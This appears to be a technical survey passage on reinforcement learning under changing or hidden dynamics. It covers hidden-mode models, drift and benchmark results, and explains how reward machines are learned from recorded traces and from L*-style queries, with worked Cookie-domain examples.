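If the world switches among a few recurring sets of rules, the current set can be part of the hidden state. *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang, 1999) calls each set a mode. Its example is a lift controller that works in a morning rush hour, an evening rush hour and a quiet period. The controller observes the lifts' positions and calls, but has to infer the mode from the pattern of calls.

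In their hidden-mode model, each mode $m$ has its own transition probabilities $P_m(s' \mid s,a)$ and its own rewards. At each step the mode changes from $m$ to $n$ with a fixed probability $x_{mn}$, whatever the agent does. If we treat the pair $(m,s)$ as the full state, we get

$$P\bigl((n,s') \mid (m,s), a\bigr) = x_{mn}\, P_m(s' \mid s,a).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on time. The changing MDP has become a POMDP with fixed rules, in which the agent observes $s$ but not $m$.

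The agent can now keep a belief about the mode. Suppose the ice on a frozen lake is either firm or slick, and the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 on firm ice and 0.4 on slick ice. The ice switches between the two with probability 0.1 per step. If the agent starts with even odds and its first move goes as intended, the probability that the ice was firm rises to 2/3. Allowing for a possible switch reduces this to 0.63. A second successful move raises it to 0.72 and a slip then lowers it to 0.47, both after the same allowance. An agent that knows the movement and switching probabilities only has to infer which kind of ice it is on, without relearning how to move each time the ice changes.

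The hidden-mode model also has fewer parameters to learn than a general POMDP. With $M$ modes, $N$ visible states and $K$ actions, it has $N^2MK + M^2$ parameters, while the equivalent POMDP has $M^2N^2K$. Choi and colleagues tested it on a traffic-light problem with 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, where the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters and the POMDP has 1,152. Their learning algorithm for the hidden-mode model improved faster with more data than the standard POMDP version and ran much faster. It could also learn models with several hundred states and a few modes, for which the POMDP version did not finish in a reasonable time.

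These savings depend on strong assumptions. The designer has to know the number of modes, and the agent's actions must not affect which mode comes next. The Cookie domain violates the second assumption because, if we treat "cookie in the green room" as a mode, the agent changes the mode by pressing the button or eating the cookie. Choi et al. suggest that in such cases the mode should follow its own MDP, with transitions that depend on the action.

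Later work also relies on regular switching. Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, study environments that switch according to a Markov chain. They find a closed-form solution for the expected returns under a fixed policy, and the solution depends on the chain's statistical properties.

### Drift without an end

Formally, we can always restore fixed rules by adding time to the state. If the dynamics at time $t$ are $P_t$, then the pair $(t,s)$ moves to $(t+1,s')$ with the fixed probability $P_t(s' \mid s,a)$. Whether an agent can learn these probabilities depends on whether it visits the same pair more than once.

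Tricky Gridworld, from *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has 8 by 3 cells, and strong winds blow through three of the columns at certain times. Episodes last up to 200 steps, so an agent that can see the clock faces an ordinary MDP with $24 \times 200 = 4{,}800$ states. Because the clock restarts with each episode, the agent can visit each of these states again in later episodes.

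If the clock never restarts, each pair $(t,s)$ occurs at most once, so the agent has the same difficulty as one that treats its whole history as the state. It can't learn anything about the next time step from its experience at the current one unless something connects $P_t$ with $P_{t+1}$. Choi et al. say that learning is impossible if the changes have no regularity.

Drift can be regular enough to learn. If the chance of moving as intended goes up or down by 0.1 at random but stays between 0.4 and 0.8, it has only five possible values, and the lake fits the hidden-mode model with five modes. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) instead assumes that at most one of a system's mechanisms changes, at an unknown time, which suits a machine that may break once. The agent doesn't need to have seen the fault before, because this assumption leaves a limited number of places to look for it.

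If the drift is slow but never returns to earlier conditions, the agent can at least follow it. Suppose a probability near 1/2 rises by 0.001 per step, and the agent estimates it from the last $n$ outcomes. With $n = 100$, random noise gives a typical error of 0.05, and the average also lags about 0.05 behind the current value. With $n = 400$, the noise is about half as large, but the lag grows to about 0.2. More data cannot remove the error, because the probability was lower when the older outcomes occurred.

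### Gridworld tests with changing rules

In *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments*, Sefrin, Radons and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a maze with a moving target. The target followed a fixed route, and the agent earned a reward of 1 if it met the target during the episode. Once an agent had succeeded in four of its last five episodes, the target switched to a second route. The agent had advance information that a switch might come, but not when. No sequence of actions worked for both routes, so behavior that succeeded on the first route hurt performance on the second.

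The agents had a forgetting mechanism that constantly pulled their policies back towards random choice. The researchers compared an ordinary agent with a simulated hybrid agent that used a quantum computation to find rewarded action sequences sooner. The table gives the number of episodes each agent needed to reach four successes out of five, averaged over 100 runs.

| Forgetting rate | Ordinary agent, first route | Ordinary agent, second route | Hybrid agent, first route | Hybrid agent, second route |
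|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57 | 171 | 35 | 101 |
| 0.02 | 61 | 127 | 41 | 84 |
| 0.05 | 108 | 122 | 50 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 371 | 381 | 80 | 85 |

With little forgetting, the ordinary agent took three times as long to learn the second route as the first. More forgetting narrowed the gap, but mostly by slowing the learning of the first route. Sefrin and colleagues classify their maze as a hidden-mode problem, with one mode for each route. But their agents do not store what they learned about a mode, and because the experiment had only one switch, it could not show whether storing it would help.

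In another set of tests, the dynamics changed instead of the rewards. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for building such environments. In its version of FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agents prepared for a lake on which they moved in the intended direction with probability 0.7. After their first move in the test, this probability changed to 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, and the agents received no notice.

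As the ice got slicker, a deep Q-learning agent reached the goal in 91%, 66% and then 22% of episodes. A planner that guards against the worst case managed 97%, 88% and 60%. The lack of notice may not explain the whole decline, because slipperier ice can make the crossing harder even for an agent that knows about it. But a third method, which learns the new dynamics as it acts, improved from 49% to 56% to 67%, so the Q-learning agent could have done much better on the slickest ice.

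Keplinger and colleagues also let the probability fall from 1 to 0.4 over the first three moves, and compared agents with and without notice of the change. With notice, the planners received a current model of the lake and the Q-learning agent did some extra training on it. The researchers conclude that notice generally improves performance, but their FrozenLake results don't support this. Only one of the seven agents they tested both ways scored higher with notice, and the Q-learning agent's score fell from 27% to 10%. In CliffWalking, another gridworld, notice helped four of the seven.

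*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on a large language model in a two-room grid with a locked door and three keys. The blue key opened the door for 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and nobody told the agent about the switch. The agent stores explicit rules about the environment together with the evidence for them. The blue key's failures after the switch led it to drop the old rule and experiment again. On random seeds held out from development, the agent solved 69.6% of episodes, while a version that could not act on learned rules solved 1.3%.

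### A labelling function that depends on history

Boone and Rens give a formal definition of non-stationary observations. They need it to extend an algorithm that learns reward machines by asking queries. Let $Z$ be the set of labels an agent can receive, with "null" for a step on which nothing notable happens. A history-dependent labelling function $\lambda(a,h)$ gives the label for taking action $a$ after history $h$. A non-stationary labelling function $\lambda^{ns}(a,s)$ looks only at the current state and gives the set of labels that might occur there. The two must agree in the sense that

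$$\lambda(a,h) \in \lambda^{ns}(a, \mathrm{last}(h)),$$

where $\mathrm{last}(h)$ is the final state in the history.

Boone and Rens colour the rooms of the Cookie domain differently, with the button in a yellow room and the cookie in a red or a blue one. In their partially observed version, with the colours changed to orange, green and blue, the state is just the room the agent is in. Looking around the green room can produce either "cookie in green room" or "green room empty", and the blue room works the same way. The other actions have only one possible label each. For example, pressing the button in the orange room always gives "button pressed", and trying to eat in the green room always gives "green room empty", because no cookie is left afterwards.

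The definition calls a label non-stationary if the current room and action allow more than one label and the history determines which one occurs. It doesn't involve time or probability. This works for the second room an agent searches, but not for the first. Two agents can press the button, go to the green room and look around, and only one of them sees a cookie. Their histories of rooms and actions are identical, so no function of those histories can give both labels. The definition fits the example only if the history also records where the cookie landed, which the agent cannot see. A more general definition would give each label a probability that depends on the history.

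### Is "non-stationary" the right word?

In probability theory, a process is stationary if its statistics do not depend on when we start observing it. The rules of the Cookie domain are stationary in this sense, so "history-dependent" or "non-Markovian" describes the observations better than "non-stationary". Even a memoryless agent's averages converge if it keeps its policy fixed. For example, an agent that visits the three rooms equally often will keep finding a cookie on a quarter of its visits to the green room. The chance on a particular visit still depends on what happened just before, but this dependence does not change over time.

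The term "non-stationary" fits better when the agent is learning. Its policy changes, so its data have different statistics early and late in training, and a table based on the early data can be wrong later. To the learner, this may look just like a change in the rules. An outside observer could hold the policy fixed and watch the averages. If they keep changing, the agent's learning is not the cause. But no finite record can fully establish whether the rules changed, because a hidden mode that rarely switches might produce the same data.

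The choice of word matters because it suggests a remedy. When the rules change, forgetting old data can help, as it did in the maze with the moving target. Forgetting doesn't help the cookie agent, because the right estimate can go from 1/2 to 1 as soon as the agent looks into the blue room. The agent needs separate entries for different histories. Toro Icarte and his co-authors give a reward machine for this domain with four states: there is no cookie, the cookie could be in either room, it is in the green room, and it is in the blue room. In these states, the chance of finding a cookie on entering the green room is 0, 1/2, 1 and 0, respectively, and these chances stay the same when the agent's policy changes.

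## How can a reward machine be learned from recorded experience when the state is hidden?

Someone who knows the rules of the Cookie domain can write its four-state reward machine by hand, but an agent that doesn't know them has only a record of its observations, actions and rewards. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues showed in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) how to search such a record for a reward machine that can serve as the agent's memory, and they extended the method in 2021.

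The agent starts with a labelling function that detects seven events. Four are being in the hallway, the orange room, the green room and the blue room. The other three are being in the same room as a cookie, pressing the button and eating a cookie. The agent also collects traces, which are recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards. Many machines fit the same traces, so the method needs a way to choose the best one.

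### Three machines with the same rewards

Methods for learning finite-state machines often search for the smallest machine that reproduces the recorded outputs. Here, that machine has one state and outputs 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise. Because its state never changes, it gives the agent no information beyond the current observation. An agent using it finds at best one cookie every 5.8 room visits, the same limit as for any memoryless agent.

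A three-state machine is enough for optimal behaviour. It starts in $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the agent presses the button. If the agent then finds the blue room empty, the machine moves to $u_2$. Eating a cookie gives a reward of 1 and returns the machine to $u_0$. The best policy is to press the button in $u_0$, look in the blue room in $u_1$ and go to the green room in $u_2$. This takes 2.5 room visits per cookie on average.

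The three-state machine still does not record everything the agent could know. Just after the button press, the machine is in $u_1$ and the cookie has a 1/2 chance of being in the blue room. If the agent then searches the green room first and finds it empty, the cookie is certain to be in the blue room, but the machine stays in $u_1$. An agent that always searches the blue room first never encounters this case.

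The four-state machine has a state for each of the four things the agent can believe about the cookie:

| Machine state | Probabilities (no cookie, green room, blue room) | Events that change the machine state |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | 1, 0, 0 | Button pressed: go to $u_1$ |
| $u_1$ | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | Cookie in green room, or blue room empty: go to $u_2$. Cookie in blue room, or green room empty: go to $u_3$ |
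| $u_2$ | 0, 1, 0 | Cookie eaten: earn 1 and go to $u_0$. Button pressed: go to $u_1$ |
| $u_3$ | 0, 0, 1 | Cookie eaten: earn 1 and go to $u_0$. Button pressed: go to $u_1$ |

Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted to search directly for machines with the best optimal policy. By that standard, the three-state machine would be good enough. But they would have had to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate machine, which they judged would take too much computation. They instead look for machines that predict well, like the four-state machine.

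The smallest machine fails in the same way in the task from Wu and colleagues, where the agent must fetch a key, visit a toilet in a locked room and then sit on a sofa. Two states are enough to predict the reward correctly, one for before the agent has reached the toilet and one for after. But this machine does not record whether the agent has the key, so the agent cannot tell from the corridor whether it can enter the locked room.

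### Perfect reward machines

Let $h$ be a history that ends with the observation $o$, and let $u$ be the machine state at that point. The agent then takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and observes $o'$. A reward machine is perfect if, for every action and every history that any policy can produce,

$$\Pr(o', r \mid h, a) = \Pr(o', r \mid o, u, a).$$

The definition concerns the environment's rewards and puts no condition on the rewards the machine outputs, so an agent can use a perfect machine purely as memory.

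Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation. We can therefore build a machine with one state for each reachable belief and a separate event for every pair of action and observation, so that its transitions match the belief updates. The machine then always tracks the correct belief, which predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does.

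The condition can fail even in a tiny environment. In the four-square corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues, the robot can keep moving east without seeing the goal. The probability that it is in the fourth square then rises from 0.450 to 0.736, 0.851, 0.944 and so on, but never reaches 1. The chance of seeing the goal on the next move also keeps changing, so no machine with finitely many states can predict it exactly.

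As the 2019 paper states, the theorem guarantees a perfect machine for some labelling function, which may not be the one the designer supplied. For example, if the Cookie agent had no detector for the button, no machine could distinguish visits to the orange room in which the agent pressed the button from visits in which it didn't.

A second theorem states that an optimal policy based on a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem. With a perfect machine, the observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. The labelling function and the machine's rules then determine the next machine state, so the same argument applies to every later step. The pairs of observation and machine state therefore form an ordinary MDP, in which the agent can expect the same future rewards as if it remembered the full history. A machine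 can also support an optimal policy without being perfect, as the three-state machine does.

### Scoring a machine by what can happen next

The most direct way to find a perfect machine would be to fit a model of $\Pr(o', r \mid o, u, a)$ for each candidate and keep the machine whose model predicts best. This takes a lot of computation, especially if the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a simpler test of how well the machine separates possible next events from impossible ones. For example, in state $u_3$ of the four-state machine, the agent cannot find a cookie in the green room.

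Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be the set of events at step $t$ of trace $i$, and $x_{i,t}$ the machine state after reading it. $N_{u,\sigma}$ contains every set of events that came directly after $\sigma$, anywhere in the traces, when the machine was in state $u$. The method looks for the machine that minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_t \log \bigl|N_{x_{i,t},\,\sigma_{i,t}}\bigr|,$$

subject to a limit $u_{\max}$ on the number of machine states. The logarithm comes from treating everything in $N$ as equally likely. The probability of what actually happened next is then $1/|N|$, and minimising the sum maximises the likelihood of the traces.

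Suppose we record one step each time the agent visits a room or the hallway, and one when it eats a cookie. We might get this trace: hallway, green room empty, hallway, button pressed, hallway, green room empty, hallway, cookie in blue room, cookie eaten, hallway, button pressed, hallway, cookie in green room.

Every step that starts outside the hallway costs nothing, because in this trace each of those events was always followed by the same thing. The six steps that start in the hallway account for all the differences. With logarithms to base 2, the costs are as follows:

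| Machine | State in the hallway | What came next | Size of $N$ | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-state | the only state | button pressed, green room empty, cookie in green room, cookie in blue room | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Three-state | $u_0$ | button pressed, green room empty | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three-state | $u_1$ | green room empty, cookie in green room, cookie in blue room | 3 | 3 | 4.8 |
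| Four-state | $u_0$ | button pressed, green room empty | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Four-state | $u_1$ | green room empty, cookie in green room | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four-state | $u_3$ | cookie in blue room | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The totals are 12 for the one-state machine, 7.8 for the three-state machine and 5 for the four-state machine. The four-state total consists of 3 from the agent's own choice of where to go before there is a cookie and 2 from the cookie's random placement. A machine with a separate state for every step could memorise this trace and reduce the total to zero without learning anything useful, so the method limits the number of states and needs many traces.

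This objective does not include rewards. Once the method has chosen a machine, it sets the output for each combination of machine state and set of events to the average reward recorded for that combination in the traces. In the Cookie domain, this gives about 1 for eating a cookie and 0 for everything else.

### Does a perfect machine always get the best score?

Toro Icarte and colleagues state in a third theorem that any perfect machine within the size limit minimises the objective, given unlimited traces from a policy that gives every action some minimum probability. In the published reviews of the original paper from NeurIPS (2019), a machine learning conference, one reviewer could not follow the last sentence of the proof and suspected a discrepancy between the objective and the definition of a perfect machine.

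The objective can score a larger machine above a perfect one. The definition of a perfect machine lets the agent use its full observation, including its exact position, but the objective uses only events, which reveal only that the agent is in the hallway. Suppose the doors are several squares apart and the traces record every step. An agent that has just left the green room cannot be in the orange or the blue room one step later. A machine with an extra state for "just left the green room" can rule these rooms out, so it scores better than the perfect four-state machine, even though the extra state is useless to an agent that can see its own position.

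The theorem therefore needs a further condition, for example that the events distinguish all the observations. In the Cookie domain, shortening the traces removes this particular problem.

### Shortening the traces

Toro Icarte and colleagues delete each step whose events are the same as those of the step before. If an agent spends eight steps in a row in the hallway with the same events, only one remains. In their Cookie domain, this shortens a million steps to about 49,000 on average. The agent can go on to any of the three rooms from anywhere in the hallway, so its exact position there no longer helps to predict the next entry in the shortened trace.

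Compression relies on repeats carrying no information. If a door opened only after two button presses in a row, the shortened trace would show only one press, and the reason the door opened would be lost. Compression can also produce a machine that works incorrectly when the agent meets the same events many times in a row. The method therefore adds the constraint that if reading $\sigma$ brings the machine into state $u$, reading $\sigma$ again must leave it there.

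The method also merges traces that begin the same way into a prefix tree, in which each branch is a trace and each node is a possible beginning. Because a reward machine is deterministic, the same beginning always leads to the same state. The search can therefore assign one machine state to each node and weight the node's contribution to the objective by the number of traces that pass through it.

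### Searching for the best machine

There are far too many machines to try them all. Nine combinations of events can occur in the Cookie domain, so a four-state machine has $4 \times 9 = 36$ transitions to set. Each can lead to any of four states, which gives $4^{36}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, possibilities. The 2021 version compares four ways of searching:

- Mixed integer linear programming writes the problem as linear constraints on whole-number and continuous variables and passes it to a commercial solver.
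- Constraint programming uses a different commercial solver that accepts more general constraints, so the problem needs only one variable per transition.
- Local search with restarts begins with a random machine and scores every machine that differs from it by one transition. It moves to the best of these, and repeats until no such change helps. It then starts again from another random machine.
- Tabu search makes the same kind of moves but keeps a list of the last 100 machines it has visited. It always moves to the best neighbouring machine that is not on the list, even if the score gets worse, so it can leave a dead end without starting again.

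Unlike the two local methods, the two solvers can prove that a solution is optimal if they have enough time. But each step of a local method takes little computation. For example, each of the 36 transitions in a four-state Cookie machine can be redirected to three other states, so if we only redirect transitions, there are 108 neighbours to score.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods on 120 problems from the Cookie domain and two similar gridworlds, one where the agent has to follow a symbol and one where it has to find two keys. For each domain, they collected five training sets at each of four sizes by acting at random, and they capped the machines at either five or ten states. Each method had ten minutes per problem on 62 processor cores. The table shows the number of problems on which each method found the best of the four methods' machines. A tie counts for every method involved.

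| Steps in training set | Problems | Integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search with restarts | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 8 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 8 |
| All | 120 | 38 | 60 | 85 | 28 |

Local search with restarts was best or joint best on 85 problems, including all those with a million steps. If anything, the comparison put the local methods at a disadvantage, because it used their average score over five runs and compared simple Python programs with sophisticated commercial software. Tabu search, the method chosen in the 2019 paper, usually scored close to local search even when it did worse.

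The scores are also consistent with four states being enough for the Cookie domain. With a million steps, local search had an average score of 26,462.6 with up to five states and 26,461.7 with up to ten (lower is better), so the extra states made almost no difference. With only 1,000 steps, allowing up to ten states lowered the score for integer programming from 12.6 to 6.5. Much of that improvement was probably overfitting, since there was no comparable gain on the larger data sets.

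In the 2019 experiments, most of the machines that tabu search found scored at least as well on the training traces as a perfect machine written by hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues infer that either the search found a perfect machine or the training data had gaps. Their inference depends on the third theorem, and a good score is weaker evidence than they suggest, because an imperfect machine can score as well as a perfect one.

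### Relearning the machine while acting

The agent cannot know in advance whether its traces cover everything that can happen. It therefore keeps checking the machine while it learns a policy:

1. The agent acts at random for a warm-up period, 200,000 steps in the experiments, and records the traces.
2. The search finds a machine that fits these traces.
3. The agent starts to learn a policy that chooses actions from the current observation and machine state.
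4. After each step, it checks whether the new set of events is in $N_{u,\sigma}$ for the previous machine state and events.
5. If it is not, the agent adds the current trace to its records and searches again.
6. If the search finds a machine with a lower cost, the agent adopts it, discards its policy and starts to learn a new one. Otherwise, it keeps the old machine and policy.

Suppose the agent never pressed the button during the warm-up while it knew a cookie was in the blue room. The traces then don't show what such a press does, so the learned machine might wrongly stay in $u_3$ after one. Later, the agent presses the button in this situation and finds the new cookie in the green room. This triggers a new search, because the machine has never been in $u_3$ when the agent found a cookie in the green room. The extra trace is evidence for adding the missing transition from $u_3$ to $u_1$.

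The check detects only events that the machine wrongly rules out, so it can't catch a machine that rules out too little. After enough experience, the one-state machine allows every event that can follow the hallway, so it never triggers the check, although it is a bad machine. The method relies on the original search to reject such machines.

The agent must also keep exploring. Parac and colleagues observe that when a policy exploits a known machine, its traces concentrate on near-optimal paths and miss the failures and alternative routes needed to learn a good machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues make their agents choose a random action 10% of the time, which helps keep the traces varied. A learner can also seek missing evidence by asking queries, as the agent in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* did when it recovered the four-state machine in all ten trials.

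Discarding the policy is wasteful because the agent has to relearn skills such as walking between rooms. In 2021, Toro Icarte and colleagues still listed transferring old policies to a new machine as an open problem, although they pointed to a simple method that other researchers had proposed for reusing some Q-values in fully observed environments.

QRM, the version of Q-learning that updates every machine state after each step, can learn from impossible experiences when part of the state is hidden. A modified version updates a machine state only if the new events are in its set $N_{u,\sigma}$. When the agent finds a cookie in the green room, for example, it does not update $u_0$ or $u_3$. With learned machines, agents reached an optimal policy in the Cookie domain.

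### A hidden force that the objective can miss

Toro Icarte and colleagues also give an example where their method can fail. An agent earns a reward for eating a cookie, but an unseen force pulls the agent down, so when it tries to move up, it will probably move down instead. Pressing a button switches the force off, and pressing it again switches the force back on. The agent should press the button once and then go to the cookie.

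The only events are "button pressed" and "cookie eaten". A perfect machine has two states, one for each setting of the force, and changes state whenever the agent presses the button. But the force only makes the cookie harder to reach, not impossible. With enough data, the same events can therefore follow in either machine state, and the sets $N$ are as large as those of a one-state machine. The two machines have the same cost, so the search does not favor the perfect one.

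Even if the search found the perfect machine, the modified QRM would still learn incorrectly, because every experience with the force on looks possible with the force off. The agent would therefore use failed upward moves to update the policy for the machine state in which moving up works.

Counting how often each event follows could help fix the objective, since the agent will reach the cookie more often when the force is off, but these frequencies also depend on the agent's behaviour policy. The set of possible next events does not depend on the policy, as long as the policy gives every action some probability. By using sets, Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid some of the apparent instability that hidden state causes, but they lose information about probabilities. They decided against the more demanding approach of predicting the next observation from the current observation, machine state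 and action. Such a model would detect the force, because the same upward move from the same square would have different results in the two machine states.

### Separate machines for rewards and observations

Wu and colleagues also look for the smallest machine, but they learn two. A reward machine predicts the next reward, and a transition machine predicts the next observation. In the example with the key and the toilet, the reward machine records whether the agent has visited the toilet, and the transition machine records whether it has the key. The agent chooses actions based on its observation and the states of both machines.

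Their algorithm learns each machine by building a prefix tree and merging its nodes one pair at a time. It merges two nodes unless the traces show that the same observation and action led to different results from each. If the traces contain enough evidence to separate all the states that differ, the algorithm returns the smallest correct machine.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm was much faster than two earlier methods, one based on hidden Markov models and the other an integer-programming method from *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024). On a 4 by 4 grid, it took 3.9 seconds, while the other two took more than 6,000 and about 5,500 seconds. On a 5 by 5 grid, it took 56 seconds and both of the others ran out of time. Wu and colleagues did not test Toro Icarte and colleagues' local search because, they argue, its running time and quality depend only on tuning. The results therefore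 do not show which of these two approaches is better.

The order of learning also matters. Wu and colleagues learn the transition machine first and add its state to the observations used to learn the reward machine. On a 25 by 25 grid with 10,000 traces, this produced a reward machine with 2 states. Without this step, the reward machine also had to account for hidden changes in the agent's movement, so it had 15 states with 10,000 traces and 218 with only 1,000.

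The algorithm works only in deterministic environments, so it can't handle the Cookie domain, where a button puts the cookie in a random room. Probabilistic machines can represent this case. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) learns a model of the environment from recorded data. One version of its method found the smallest state space and the optimal policy in a simplified Cookie domain.

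### What the method must be given

Toro Icarte and colleagues' agent does not need to know the environment's probabilities, its hidden states or the rule behind the reward. But the designer still has to supply several things:

- a finite set of events that are detailed enough for a good machine to exist;
- a labelling function that detects them without errors;
- a maximum number of machine states;
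- a warm-up period long enough for random actions to produce the important events;
- enough computing power to repeat the search whenever the machine fails.

Choosing the events is probably the hardest part. The NeurIPS reviewers were also concerned that preparing the labelling function did not look trivial, and Toro Icarte and colleagues agree that it may be an obstacle to using the method. A set of events that is too small can leave out the one that matters, such as the button press. A larger set slows the search, because every additional combination of events adds a transition to each machine state and so more neighbouring machines to score. This was manageable in the three gridworlds, where the search took less than two and a half minutes on 62 processor cores with a million training steps.

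Some later methods learn the events too. Hyde and Santos find the triggers for the machine's transitions directly in the data, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers the labelling function together with the machine.

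## How can a reward machine be learned by asking queries?

The agents in the last section learned from whatever traces their behaviour produced. An agent that can choose its experiments may learn faster. It can pick a sequence of events whose rewards it doesn't know, make that sequence happen, and record the rewards it receives.

Most methods of this kind use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. In L*, a learner can ask a teacher two types of question. In a membership query, the learner gives a sequence of events and asks what rewards follow. In an equivalence query, the learner presents its current hypothesis, a whole reward machine, and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher replies with a counterexample, a sequence for which the hypothesis gives the wrong rewards.

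### The observation table

Suppose an agent can detect two events, coffee ($c$) and office ($o$). It earns 1 for the first coffee it delivers and nothing for later ones. The learner does not know this rule.

It keeps its answers in an observation table. Each row stands for the events so far, each column for a possible continuation, and each cell holds the reward for the last event of the combined sequence. The last reward is enough because, as van Heerdt explains in *Efficient Inference of Mealy Machines*, the earlier rewards are themselves the last rewards of shorter sequences. The learner starts with the empty sequence and its two one-event extensions:

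| Events so far | Then $c$ | Then $o$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | 1 |
| $o$ | 0 | 0 |

If two sequences have the same row, the learner provisionally assigns them to the same machine state. The main rows represent states. The other rows, called extension rows, each add one event to a main row's sequence and show where that event leads. The table is closed if every extension row matches some main row.

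At first the only main row is the empty sequence, with the values (0, 0). The row for $c$ is (0, 1), so the table is not closed. The learner makes $c$ a main row and adds its extensions, $cc$ and $co$. Their rows are (0, 1) and (0, 0), which both match main rows, so the table is now closed.

The learner can now build a hypothesis with two states, "no coffee" and "carrying coffee". Because the row for $co$ matches the row for the empty sequence, this machine returns to its start state after a delivery and so rewards every delivery. The sequence $coco$ is a counterexample, since its true rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0 and the hypothesis outputs 0, 1, 0, 1.

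The learner makes the counterexample and all its beginnings ($c$, $co$, $coc$ and $coco$) into main rows, and adds the missing extensions. This exposes a conflict. The empty sequence and $co$ have the same row, but if we add a coffee to each, we get $c$ with (0, 1) and $coc$ with (0, 0). A table is consistent if two main rows that match still match after any further event, so this one is inconsistent. The continuation that separates the two sequences is a coffee followed by an office, and the learner adds it as a new column:

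| Events so far | Then $c$ | Then $o$ | Then $c$, $o$ | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, $o$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | No coffee yet |
| $c$, $cc$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Carrying coffee |
| $co$, $coc$, $coco$ and their extensions | 0 | 0 | 0 | Already delivered |

The table is closed and consistent, and its three distinct rows give the correct three-state machine.

This machine has six transitions, but the full table has 11 rows and 33 cells, which cover 28 different sequences. The number of queries still grows more slowly than the number of possible machines. If the agent can detect $k$ events, the smallest correct machine has $n$ states and the longest counterexample has $m$ events, then a version of L* for machines with outputs needs on the order of $k^2 + kmn^2$ membership queries and at most about $n$ equivalence queries. It always ends with the smallest correct machine.

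### Answering a query by planning

In reinforcement learning, there is usually no teacher who knows the reward machine, so the agent has to answer the learner's queries by acting in the environment. Rens and colleagues study an agent that knows the transition probabilities and the labelling function but not the rewards. If the learner asks about the sequence map, guide, treasure, the agent has to experience these three events in this order. Its actions sometimes fail, so it may need more than one attempt.

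This is a planning problem. Let the query be $z_1 z_2 \dots z_k$. The agent plans over pairs $(s, i)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $i$ is the number of events in the query that have already occurred. If an action leads to state $s'$, the pair changes as follows:

$$(s,i) \to \begin{cases} (s', i+1) & \text{if the event is } z_{i+1} \\ (s', i) & \text{if nothing notable happens} \\ (s_0, 0) & \text{if any other event occurs.} \end{cases}$$

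In the last case the attempt has failed, so the agent resets the environment and starts again from $s_0$. The agent has its answer when $i$ reaches $k$.

Rens and colleagues give two ways to choose a policy. The first, MAX, maximises the probability $\alpha$ that a single attempt succeeds. After $n$ attempts the agent has its answer with probability $1 - (1-\alpha)^n$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$, five attempts are enough 97% of the time. The second, MIN, minimises the expected number of steps, including resets. For example, a short route might take three steps and work half the time, while a safe route takes twenty steps and works 90% of the time. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the short route takes about seven steps on average and the safe one about 22, so MAX would choose the safe route and MIN the short one. A standard program for analysing probabilistic systems can compute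 either policy in polynomial time. All the experiments use MIN.

Equivalence queries are harder to answer because no single experiment can show that a machine is right about every sequence. The agent acts on its hypothesized machine and watches for a reward that differs from the machine's prediction.

### The expert's value

Acting on the hypothesis may not reveal its errors. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that treasure is worthless. The best policy under this hypothesis avoids the treasure, so the agent never discovers its mistake. An overly optimistic hypothesis is easier to correct, because the agent goes after the reward and finds that it isn't there.

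Rens and colleagues therefore ask a domain expert for a value $V_{\text{expert}}$, an average reward per step that the agent ought to be able to achieve. Each time the learner completes its table, the agent does the following:

1. It builds the hypothesis $H$ and computes the best policy for the product of $H$ and the environment. Call this policy's average reward per step $V(H)$.
2. If $V(H)$ is below $V_{\text{expert}}$, the hypothesis must be wrong. The agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample.
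3. Otherwise, the agent follows the policy and collects rewards, unless it comes across a counterexample.
4. After any counterexample, it goes back to asking membership queries.

They prove two guarantees. The first is that if the agent follows the best policy for $H$ indefinitely, then with probability 1 it either earns $V(H)$ per step in the long run or finds a counterexample. This holds because the agent eventually enters a set of situations that it never leaves. If $H$ is wrong about a reward somewhere in that set, the agent will run into the error. Otherwise, it receives the rewards $H$ predicts.

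The second guarantee is that if $V_{\text{expert}}$ is no higher than the best achievable average, then with probability 1 the agent learns a hypothesis with $V(H) \geq V_{\text{expert}}$. This holds because random actions, including random resets, eventually expose any error the agent could encounter, and L* needs only a limited number of counterexamples. Together, the two guarantees imply that the agent's long-run average eventually reaches the expert's value, though not necessarily the optimum.

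$V_{\text{expert}}$ must therefore be chosen carefully. If it is too low, the agent may settle for a poor policy. If it is higher than any policy can achieve, the agent will keep searching at random even after it has learned the correct machine.

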